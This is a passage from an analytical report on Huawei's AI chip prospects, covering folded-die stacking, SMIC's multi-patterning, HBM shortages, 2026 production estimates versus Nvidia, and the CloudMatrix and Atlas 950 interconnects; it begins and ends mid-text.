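With solder bumps, many signals would have to run sideways to reach a free connection, adding back the wire length that folding is meant to remove. Huawei found that the bonding pitch had to stay below three times the pitch of the die's top wiring layer. In the 2026 chip, that layer has a pitch of 0.72 µm, and the bonding pitch is about twice that.

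Hybrid bonding joins chips without solder. Each wafer has small copper pads set into an insulating surface, which the factory polishes until it is almost perfectly flat. A machine aligns two wafers, presses them together and heats them. The insulating surfaces bond to each other, and the copper pads expand and fuse. Huawei bonds whole wafers because machines that pick up and place single dies are less accurate, and LogicFolding needs an alignment error below 0.5 µm.

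### What is inside the first folded chip?

Huawei unveiled its first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone on 7 September 2026, according to TechNode (2026). Huawei says the chip's transistor density is 54% higher than the previous Kirin's, up from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre. It also claims 41% lower power and a peak clock speed nearly 13% higher.

Independent teardowns confirm the basic structure. A laboratory cut the chip open for Geekerwan, a technology video channel, and found two dies joined by copper hybrid bonding, with each major block spanning both (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*). The analysis firm Kurnal Insights photographed the dies and measured each at 120.65 square millimetres (IT之家, *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*). At a pitch of 1.5 µm, a die of that size has room for about 54 million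 connections, which is consistent with Huawei's count of more than 50 million. Only 10% to 15% of the connections carry signals.

The teardowns also show that in the chip's fastest core, most of the calculating circuits are on the upper die, and the cache (fast on-chip memory) is directly beneath the circuits that use it. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. AMD already sells processors with a separate cache die bonded to the computing die, though with far fewer connections between the two dies. The Kirin is therefore only weak evidence that Huawei can stack two layers of busy arithmetic circuits, which it would need to do to double an AI chip's computing power in the same footprint.

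Huawei's density figure counts the transistors in both layers against the footprint of one. Per square millimetre of silicon, the folded chip has about 119 million transistors, fewer than its single-layer predecessor's 155 million. One likely reason is that the lower die appears to use SMIC's older N+2 process, though neither company has confirmed this. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the previous Kirin at about 140 square millimetres. If Huawei's densities hold across the whole chip, the new one has about a third more transistors but uses 72% more silicon than the old one. Folding saved space in the phone and shortened wires, but it did not make transistors cheaper.

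### Where the power saving comes from

The 41% saving applies only to the main processor's performance core, on a benchmark that Huawei describes as a sample of everyday phone use. He Tingbo reports larger savings for the graphics processor (58%) and the neural processing unit, or NPU (66%). The NPU runs AI models, so its saving is the best guide to what folding might do for an Ascend.

The energy a circuit uses for each operation is roughly proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance it has to charge and V is the voltage. Huawei lowered the NPU's voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which by itself cuts energy per operation to 42% of the earlier level. The reported total is 34% of the earlier level, so everything else, including the shorter wires, cut energy by about another 20%. Most of the saving therefore came from the lower voltage.

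Huawei could lower the voltage because it cut the NPU's clock speed by 63%. To do the same work at that speed, the NPU needs about 2.7 times as much hardware working in parallel. Huawei's figures for power and power density imply that the NPU's footprint grew by about a quarter, which over two layers means roughly 2.5 times as much silicon. A flat NPU with that much silicon could probably have made much of the same saving, but it would have taken up far more of the phone chip.

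At full speed, the folded NPU does 141% more work than the old one, but it also produces more heat per square millimetre. Data-centre operators try to keep expensive AI chips busy, so this mode is probably a better guide to a folded Ascend than the 66% saving.

### Why yield limits the size of a stack

Bonding whole wafers gives up the main advantage of side-by-side packaging, which is that the packager can discard bad dies first. Each die is bonded to the one opposite it, good or bad, and the stack works only if both do. The table uses the SMIC defect density assumed earlier and leaves out bonding failures.

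| Area of each die | Yield of one die | Yield of a two-die stack |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (a phone chip) | 70% | 49% |
| 400 mm² (an Ascend 950 die) | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm² (near the size limit) | 12% | about 1% |

The middle row is the most relevant to Huawei's current designs. Two wafers of 400-square-millimetre dies would give about 22 working stacks. If Huawei tested the same dies first and joined them side by side, it would get about 62 working pairs, each with as much silicon as a stack. Folding would therefore need nearly three times as many wafers per chip.

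Huawei can reduce yield loss by switching off faulty parts of a die, and it says spare connections let it repair most bonding faults. Machines that place tested dies on a wafer would avoid most of the problem if they became accurate enough. IT之家 suggests that packaging yield may still be low even for phones, because Huawei puts the chip in only the Pro Max and higher models of the Mate 90.

### Heat and power delivery

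A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, or about 0.08 watts per square millimetre for a die the size of the new Kirin's. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 0.86 watts per square millimetre of logic. Stacking two H100 dies would send twice as much heat through the same surface, and the heat from the lower die would have to pass through the upper one.

The bond between the dies conducts heat badly. In *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used laser pulses to measure how well the bonding layers in a stack of six dies conduct heat. From the amount of copper, they expected about 100 watts per metre-kelvin in the upper layer of pads and 20 in the lower one, but they measured at most 4.3 and 1.8. The two layers together are only about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, so at one watt per square millimetre the temperature difference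 across them would be about half a degree. At a hot spot, it would be a few degrees. In a two-layer AI chip, the doubled heat is probably a bigger problem than the bond, though the bond would matter more in a taller stack.

He Tingbo's answer to the heat problem is to put the hottest circuits where heat escapes most easily and to avoid stacking one hot spot on another. Folding the Kirin's signal processor cut its power by 25% but its footprint by 40%, so its heat per square millimetre rose 24%. She says the 2027 version has already fixed this problem. Arranging circuits this way should be harder in an AI chip, where large areas of arithmetic circuits work at the same time, although placing cache under them would help.

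Electric current also has to cross the stack. In the Kirin, about 80,000 through-silicon vias (vertical copper connections) carry power and signals up through the lower die. According to Bùi, the space around them takes up about 8% of that die's usable area. At 0.8 volts, a 10-watt chip needs about 12 amps and a 700-watt chip needs nearly 900, so a folded AI chip would have to use more of its lower die for power delivery or deliver power another way.

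### Stacking memory on logic

Huawei also wants to stack memory on logic, because a die's area grows faster than its perimeter. In today's AI packages, data enters and leaves a logic die through its edges. Doubling the sides of a square die gives it four times the area, and so about four times the computing power, but only twice the edge, which leaves half as much bandwidth for each unit of computing power. Stacking logic on logic makes this worse, because it adds computing power without adding any edge.

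Memory bonded to the face of the logic die can connect across the die's whole area, so bandwidth can grow as fast as computing power. Huawei calls its version "System Folding" and also wants to move power delivery and optical links onto the face of the chip. It predicts this could raise hardware integration density more than a hundredfold by 2035.

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, said in 2025 that 14 nm logic stacked with 18 nm memory, both of which Chinese factories can make, could rival far newer chips. Nvidia's 2017 V100 is a rough test, because TSMC made it on a comparable 12 nm process. Its die is as large as the H100's, but its peak 16-bit speed is 125 trillion operations a second, about an eighth of the H100's.

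An eighth of the speed might be enough for decode, where the H100 spends most of its time waiting for memory. At that speed, the arithmetic for one token of a 70-billion-parameter model would take less than a millisecond, so a stack with several times the H100's memory bandwidth could decode faster than the H100. The stack would need several layers of memory, because the model takes up 70 gigabytes and one layer of that generation over a die this size would probably hold less than 20.

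Stacked memory doesn't increase arithmetic throughput, however, so it would help much less in training and prefill. Matching one H100 would take eight dies like the V100's, which would use over three times as much power. Wei's claim is therefore plausible for some inference work but not for AI chips in general.

### Which bonding tools can China buy?

Epoch AI finds that most hybrid bonding machines are outside the export controls. These include the wafer-to-wafer bonders that LogicFolding needs, made mainly by EV Group in Austria, and the die-to-wafer bonders made by Besi in the Netherlands and Applied Materials in the United States. Polishing, alignment and inspection tools are also uncontrolled. Huawei says it reached its 1.5 µm pitch on 40 nm tooling, so the bonding step does not depend on the newest lithography machines.

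The controls cover the machines that fill through-silicon vias with copper. They also cover the machines that the American company Lam Research makes to etch the holes, but not Tokyo Electron's. Epoch AI concludes that China can stack two layers and that the controls matter mainly for yield and for stacks of three or more layers. But Huawei's two-layer Kirin already needs through-silicon vias, so the controls could also matter if Huawei tries to make folded AI chips in volume.

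Chinese firms have some experience with hybrid bonding. The memory maker YMTC uses it in its flash chips, and the toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. This experience carries over only partly to logic chips, because flash memory runs much cooler and tolerates more defects.

### Will folding close the gap with Nvidia?

Huawei plans to fold several more generations of phone chips before its first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Phones are a good place to learn because their chips are small and run cool, and Huawei sells tens of millions of them. At a briefing on 13 October, Huawei said the 2027 Kirin was already in testing and performing as expected. It also named remaining problems, including design tools, differences between the layers' manufacturing processes, and power, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為首款邏輯折疊晶片量產 麒麟9050系列晶體管密度增53%*.

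Huawei (2026) expects its high-end chips to reach a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Its Kirin roadmap rises from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031. Two layers can hold at most about 310 million, twice the density of the last single-layer Kirin, so the final step probably needs a third layer or denser circuits. If three phone dies were stacked without testing and each had a 70% chance of working, only 34% of the stacks would work. The equivalence covers only the number of transistors in a given footprint, and Epoch AI expects such a chip to be less power-efficient, have a lower yield and cost more than a true 1.4 nm chip.

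Huawei's competitors can stack dies too. AMD's MI450X puts a 2 nm-class die on a 3 nm-class one. Qualcomm, which can use TSMC's newest processes, will license the patents behind LogicFolding, according to a Bloomberg report that Downing cites. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process.

Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would give Feynman more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. The unfolded Ascend of the same year would have 137 million, about a quarter as many. Two years later, the Ascend 990 would still have less than 60% of Feynman's density even if it reached the 292 million that Huawei plans for its phone chips in 2030.

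## How many of these chips can China make?

A company with weaker chips can match a rival's total computing power by making more of them. Epoch AI estimates that the average chip Nvidia ships in 2026 has almost four times the peak speed of an H100, while Huawei's average Ascend chip has about 0.6 times. At those speeds, Huawei would have to make six or seven chips for each of Nvidia's, but Epoch AI expects it to make about one for every four that Nvidia makes.

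Each Ascend chip needs working logic dies, memory, and the packaging capacity to join them. The scarcest of these limits output, and in 2026 that is probably memory.

### How SMIC prints fine circuits on older machines

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that can mass-produce logic chips at 7 nm, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. Its lithography machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while the extreme-ultraviolet machines it cannot buy use 13.5. The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure is:

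half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. NA is 1.35 on the best deep-ultraviolet machines, and k₁, which depends on the process, cannot go below 0.25. The smallest possible half-pitch is therefore about 36 nanometres, which puts the lines about 71 nanometres apart. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports measurements of a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's N+3 process, in which the tightest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, less than half that distance.

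SMIC gets below the limit by making several fine lines from each coarse one. Tom's Hardware reports that it uses self-aligned quadruple patterning on its tightest layers. The factory prints a row of coarse lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the lines, leaving two narrow walls of film for each. Repeating the process turns the two walls into four, so lines 130 nanometres apart become lines 32.5 nanometres apart. Further exposures cut the lines to length.

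A factory can also split a pattern between several masks and expose each one separately. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC now appears to expose some layers up to four times. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* estimates that exposing a layer four times makes the exposure step take at least four times as long per wafer. Self-aligned patterning needs fewer exposures, but the wafer spends more time in coating and etching machines. With either method, the factory makes fewer wafers with the same equipment.

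The extra steps also lower yield, because each one can add defects and must line up with the pattern already on the wafer. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* notes that placement errors become more serious with more repeated patterning. A misplaced cut can break a wire or leave two wires joined. Even with the extra steps, N+3 only roughly matches the density of TSMC's 6 nm process. It remains well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*.

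### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, figures it calls conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to raise 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000.

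Even the lower figure of 20,000 wafers a month would cover Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. With two dies in each and 80% of packages working, that takes 2.7 million good dies. A wafer yields about 62 good dies at the SMIC defect density assumed earlier, so Huawei would need about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month. That is 18% of the lower figure and 6% of SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026. If yields were half as good, Huawei would need twice as many wafers, which SMIC could still supply.

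However, Huawei is not SMIC's only customer for these wafers. Ten million phone chips the size of the Kirin 9020 would take about 28,000 wafers, two-thirds as many as a year's supply of Ascend 950s. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that, for Chinese designers as a whole, wafer capacity is a more immediate constraint than chip design. A small designer may well have trouble getting wafers even if Huawei does not.

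The foundry SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised prices. Most of that capacity makes older kinds of chip, so these results don't settle how many AI chips China can make. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said the growth in shipments came mainly from chips other than CPUs and GPUs. Huawei is also adding two dedicated factories, which Tom's Hardware says could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines.

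### Why memory is harder

A stack of high-bandwidth memory consists of eight or more dies of DRAM, the standard type of working memory. The manufacturer thins the dies, fills vertical holes through them with copper, and bonds them on top of a base die, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, gets yields of only 20% to 30% on HBM3E, the memory generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, a 25% yield would mean each layer is stacked successfully 84% of the time, and a 70% yield would mean 96%. With twelve layers, the same success rates would give yields of about 13% and 59%. In tests, CXMT's stacks also performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation.

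The memory controls therefore constrain Huawei more than its lack of advanced lithography does. Patel and colleagues point out that during trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

### How much foreign memory did China store?

Chinese firms bought large amounts of HBM before the US controls on it took effect. Washington announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month, out of 11.4 million in total. Including other suppliers, they count 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each.

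Huawei used much of this stockpile in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of it went to Huawei and that each stack holds 16 gigabytes, which gives Huawei 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts the memory in the Ascends Huawei had already built, assuming one package in five failed. That leaves enough memory at the start of 2026 for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up during the year.

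Smuggling adds an unknown amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China's supply. According to *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM on the grey market, typically at several times the price foreign buyers pay. Epoch AI estimated the smuggled amount from the published revenue of two Samsung distributors suspected of supplying this trade. It counted all revenue above their usual sales as smuggled HBM, priced at $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. If the distributors charged the higher grey-market prices, they sold less memory than Epoch AI estimated.

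### Foreign parts inside the Ascend 910C

TechInsights took apart several samples of the 910C and found logic dies from TSMC and older-generation HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples don't show how many 910Cs contain such parts, but Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

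Patel and colleagues include SMIC's dies in their count of Huawei's 2025 output, whereas McGuire suspects that TSMC may have made nearly all the earlier Ascend dies. But Patel and colleagues also say the total would have been much lower without TSMC's dies, which they expected to run out by mid-2026. Either way, Huawei's 2025 output is a poor guide to what it can make from Chinese parts.

### Can CXMT fill the gap?

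CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM in late 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 during 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes CXMT reaches these rates at the end of each year and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. These two assumptions reduce its estimate of how many Ascend chips Huawei can build with domestic HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

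CXMT is still at an early stage with HBM. Its share-sale prospectus lists no HBM project, and Tom's Hardware's November 2026 survey found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that CXMT plans to go ahead despite the low yields because China is so short of memory. A packaging plant in Shanghai is due by the end of the year. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and its competitor Cambricon are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could both use it in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

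CXMT also has a financial reason to shift to HBM slowly. Its main business earned a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026, so each wafer it moves to HBM costs it very profitable sales of ordinary memory.

### Two memories for one logic die

Huawei responded to the HBM shortage by splitting the Ascend 950 into the 950DT, with fast memory, and the 950PR, a prefill chip with 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth. It calls both memories its own HBM, named HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT, but has not said who makes either. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, which CXMT was already making in large quantities at the start of 2026. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Epoch AI also says CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei, perhaps a hybrid of HBM and LPDDR.

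The quantities support Epoch AI's view that the 950PR's memory is not standard HBM. Huawei reportedly plans 750,000 of the chips for 2026. At 128 gigabytes each, they would need 96 million gigabytes, more than twice what Epoch AI thinks Huawei had left in its stockpile. No Chinese company was making HBM on that scale when Huawei started mass production. Nobody has published a teardown that would settle the question.

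Prices also show how scarce the faster memory is. Reuters' sources said in September that a 950PR card cost more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) and that Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT. Both use the same logic dies, so memory probably accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI found that the 950DT matched Nvidia's B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar, but it assumed a price of $20,000. At $37,000, the 950DT would provide only about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

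### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably LPDDR or similar | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
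| 950DT | Domestic HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips add up to about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's share is just under 4%. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it would reach 6%. These figures use peak speeds, which probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips.

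The estimates for the three chip types are not equally certain. Half the units are 950PRs, and that figure is Huawei's target as reported in the press. The 950DT figure looks optimistic. XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production. According to Xu, large-scale supply of 950DT systems may not start until early 2027. If no 950DTs shipped in 2026, Huawei's output would be about 1.2 million chips, equivalent to 720,000 H100s, or 3% of Nvidia's output.

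Huawei is less far behind Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters most for decode. Epoch AI makes this comparison only for the 240,000 chips with domestic HBM. Those chips supply 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia's 2026 output but about 0.5% as much arithmetic. Applying the same method to all 1.5 million Ascends gives between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's bandwidth.

### How do other estimates compare?

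| Source | Ascends in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues (September 2025), domestic HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | not given |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | about 2% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | under 4% |

McGuire gives 4% for his high case in 2026. The median figure is half of that, because he assumes half as many chips.

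Most of the difference between SemiAnalysis's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from the 950PR, which avoids the HBM shortage by using other memory. Epoch AI is no more optimistic about domestic HBM. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for at most 300,000 910Cs, while Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs would need about a million, at four each. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for large-scale inference. Huawei has since planned to use it in half its output, with those chips handling only the prefill stage.

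Press reports are broadly consistent with Epoch AI, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. A later Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times in November, reports planned production of about 750,000 of the latest chip, far short of demand.

Past forecasts were often too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues later put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000, and Epoch AI's estimate is similar. McGuire had treated that level as a very aggressive assumption. Much of the extra output depended on foreign dies and memory that Huawei can't easily replace.

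### Other Chinese chipmakers

Other Chinese companies add relatively little. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing power at about 80%, which would make the national total for 2026 about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output. Few of Huawei's competitors publish unit numbers, but revenue allows a rough comparison. Cambricon's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $890 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, while Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips for the full year. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, is supplying 100,000 processors to ByteDance this year, double its earlier plan, according to a Reuters source.

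An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the roughly 880,000 American H200s and MI325Xs that Washington had licensed by May have at least as much computing power as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November have about two-thirds as much.

### After the stockpile

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it can use only domestic HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei. CXMT's expansion should reduce that ratio to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times as its chips improve, which would cancel much of Huawei's gain.

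Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with China making 2 million DRAM wafers a month and using 30% of them for HBM, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

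But the 2028 estimate leaves out chips with slower memory, and Huawei seems to be planning more of those. Its September 2026 roadmap added the 960PR, which has a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. If Huawei made 750,000 of them in 2028, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents and raise Huawei's share from 1% to a little under 2%.

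## Can many weaker chips do the work of a few strong ones?

Huawei tries to make up for having slower chips than Nvidia by connecting more of them through a very fast network. Epoch AI says this is arguably where Huawei competes best. How far this approach can go depends on how long the chips spend waiting for each other.

### Scale-up and scale-out networks

AI data centres use two kinds of network. A scale-up network joins a limited group of chips, called the scale-up domain, at very high speed. A scale-out network joins many of these groups across a building or campus, at a fraction of that speed. In Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, the NVL72, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the rest of the rack but only 100 to chips outside it.

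Because chips that share a model have to exchange results at every step, the time for a step is roughly:

T = W ÷ (N × P) + D ÷ B

W is the total computation, N is the number of chips, P is the speed of each chip, D is the data each chip has to exchange, and B is the speed of its link. Adding chips shrinks only the first term, the computing time. Suppose a step takes 90 milliseconds of computing and 10 of communication. With eight times as many chips, each exchanging as much data as before, the step takes about 21 milliseconds, which is 4.7 times as fast.

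Software can overlap some of the communication with computation, so the chips wait less. But the slowest chip holds up all the others, and a larger group is more likely to contain a slow or broken one. A company with weak chips needs more of them for the same job, so it has to spend more on the network.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in a single scale-up domain across 16 racks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its layout. Twelve racks hold 48 servers, each with eight Ascends, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. The other four racks hold a second layer of switches.

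The second layer has seven separate planes, one for each switch chip in a node. Each plane has 16 switch chips with 48 ports apiece, one port per node. Each node therefore has as much bandwidth to the rest of the system as its chips have inside it, and the network is non-blocking, meaning all 384 chips can send at full rate at once. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, say that crossing from one node to another reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

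At these speeds copper cables reach only a metre or two, so Huawei uses copper inside each rack and optical fibre between racks. Nvidia fits its whole domain into one rack, so it needs only copper. The table compares the CloudMatrix with the GB200 version of Nvidia's rack. The power figures are SemiAnalysis estimates from April 2025, and the other figures follow from the chips' specifications.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
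|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Link bandwidth, each way | 154 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Watts per trillion operations a second | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The CloudMatrix as a whole is faster at arithmetic than Nvidia's rack and has more memory and bandwidth, but it uses more than five times as many chips and nearly four times the power.

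### What the extra power costs

The CloudMatrix draws about 2.3 times as much power as the NVL72 per unit of arithmetic. Its older transistors probably account for most of the difference, and its network adds to it. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 optical modules in the system, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2024 that using optics inside the NVL72 would have added about 20 kilowatts, or 14% of the rack's power. The gap is smaller with the older H100. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 watts per trillion operations a second, excluding the network between servers. The CloudMatrix draws about 45% more than that per unit of arithmetic.

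Chinese buyers can probably accept the CloudMatrix's higher power use. It draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 242 kilowatts for the 1.7 NVL72 racks needed to match its arithmetic speed. Over a year of constant use, the extra 317 kilowatts add up to 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, which cost about $220,000 at 8 cents each. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the system sold for about $8 million.

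China also has ample electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026. If each drew about 1.5 kilowatts, as a chip in the CloudMatrix does when its share of the system is included, they would need 2.2 gigawatts in total. The government steers data centres towards inland regions with plentiful wind and coal power. In 2022 it named Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of ten national data-centre clusters.

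Memory is a more serious problem, because making up for weaker chips by linking more of them takes more HBM, the part that China finds hardest to get. A CloudMatrix contains 3,072 stacks of HBM and an NVL72 contains 576, which works out to about three times as many stacks per unit of computing power for Huawei.

The power penalty may also grow. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, so Huawei's newer systems would need the same gain to keep the penalty at 2.3 times.

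### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is far larger, joining up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* describes 128 cabinets of 64 chips and 32 cabinets of networking equipment, covering about 1,000 square metres. Huawei rates the full system at 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) with 8-bit numbers and 16 EFLOPS with 4-bit numbers. A Rubin rack reaches about 2.5 EFLOPS in 4-bit training, so the SuperPoD has 6.5 times the arithmetic capacity with 114 times as many chips.

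A non-blocking network for that many chips would be very expensive. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, estimates that switches, cables and optical modules would make up 67% of the system's cost in a conventional full-rate network. The engineers' design cuts this share to 20% and eliminates 98% of the large switches and 93% of the optical modules.

UB-Mesh wires most chips directly to each other. Each chip connects to the other seven on its board and to the seven in the same position on the rack's other boards. Chips can forward traffic for one another, so any two chips in a rack are at most two hops apart. Sixteen racks in a four-by-four grid make a pod of 1,024 chips, with each rack wired directly to the three others in its row and the three in its column. Large switches join eight pods into a system of 8,192 chips. All these connections use UnifiedBus,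 Huawei's link technology, which also connects the ordinary processors. Nvidia's systems use a different kind of link for each of these jobs.

The design relies on most traffic staying between neighbouring chips. Liao and colleagues analysed the training of an in-house model with 2 trillion parameters. Splitting individual layers and long sequences among chips produced about 97% of the traffic, which software can usually keep between neighbours. Another 1.5% came from sending tokens to the model's experts, sub-networks that each process some of the tokens.

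In simulations of an 8,192-chip system, Huawei's wiring within the rack gave at least 93% of the training speed of a full-rate network. Liao and colleagues also estimate that parts of the network would fail every 98.5 hours on average, compared with every 13.8 hours in a conventional one, mainly because the design uses so few optical modules. These results come from Huawei's own simulator, which its engineers calibrated against prototype hardware. The simulated mixture-of-experts models had 16 or 32 experts, while DeepSeek's have hundreds, so the results are weak evidence about the models that might benefit most from a large domain.

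### Is the bandwidth guaranteed?

Each chip in Huawei's Atlas 950 has a bandwidth of about 1 terabyte a second in each direction, slightly more than a Blackwell chip. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026) reports a total of 16.3 petabytes a second. That is 2 terabytes a second per chip, so the total must count both directions.

Epoch AI points out that the terabyte figure is an injection rate, the speed at which a chip can put data into the network. The network in Nvidia's rack can carry everything that all the chips inject at once, whatever the destination. In Huawei's SuperPoD, traffic to a distant chip has to share narrower connections.

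The UB-Mesh paper allows a rough estimate of how much narrower the connections are. Each chip has 72 lanes (parallel connections), of which 16 carry traffic between racks by default. At 112 gigabits a second, a standard speed, 72 lanes give almost exactly 1 terabyte a second, so the paper probably describes the chip in the Atlas 950. The table assumes that the Atlas 950 uses the paper's default split and that each chip divides its other 56 lanes equally among its 14 direct neighbours.

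| Traffic from one chip to | Lanes | Bandwidth, each way |
|---|---|---|
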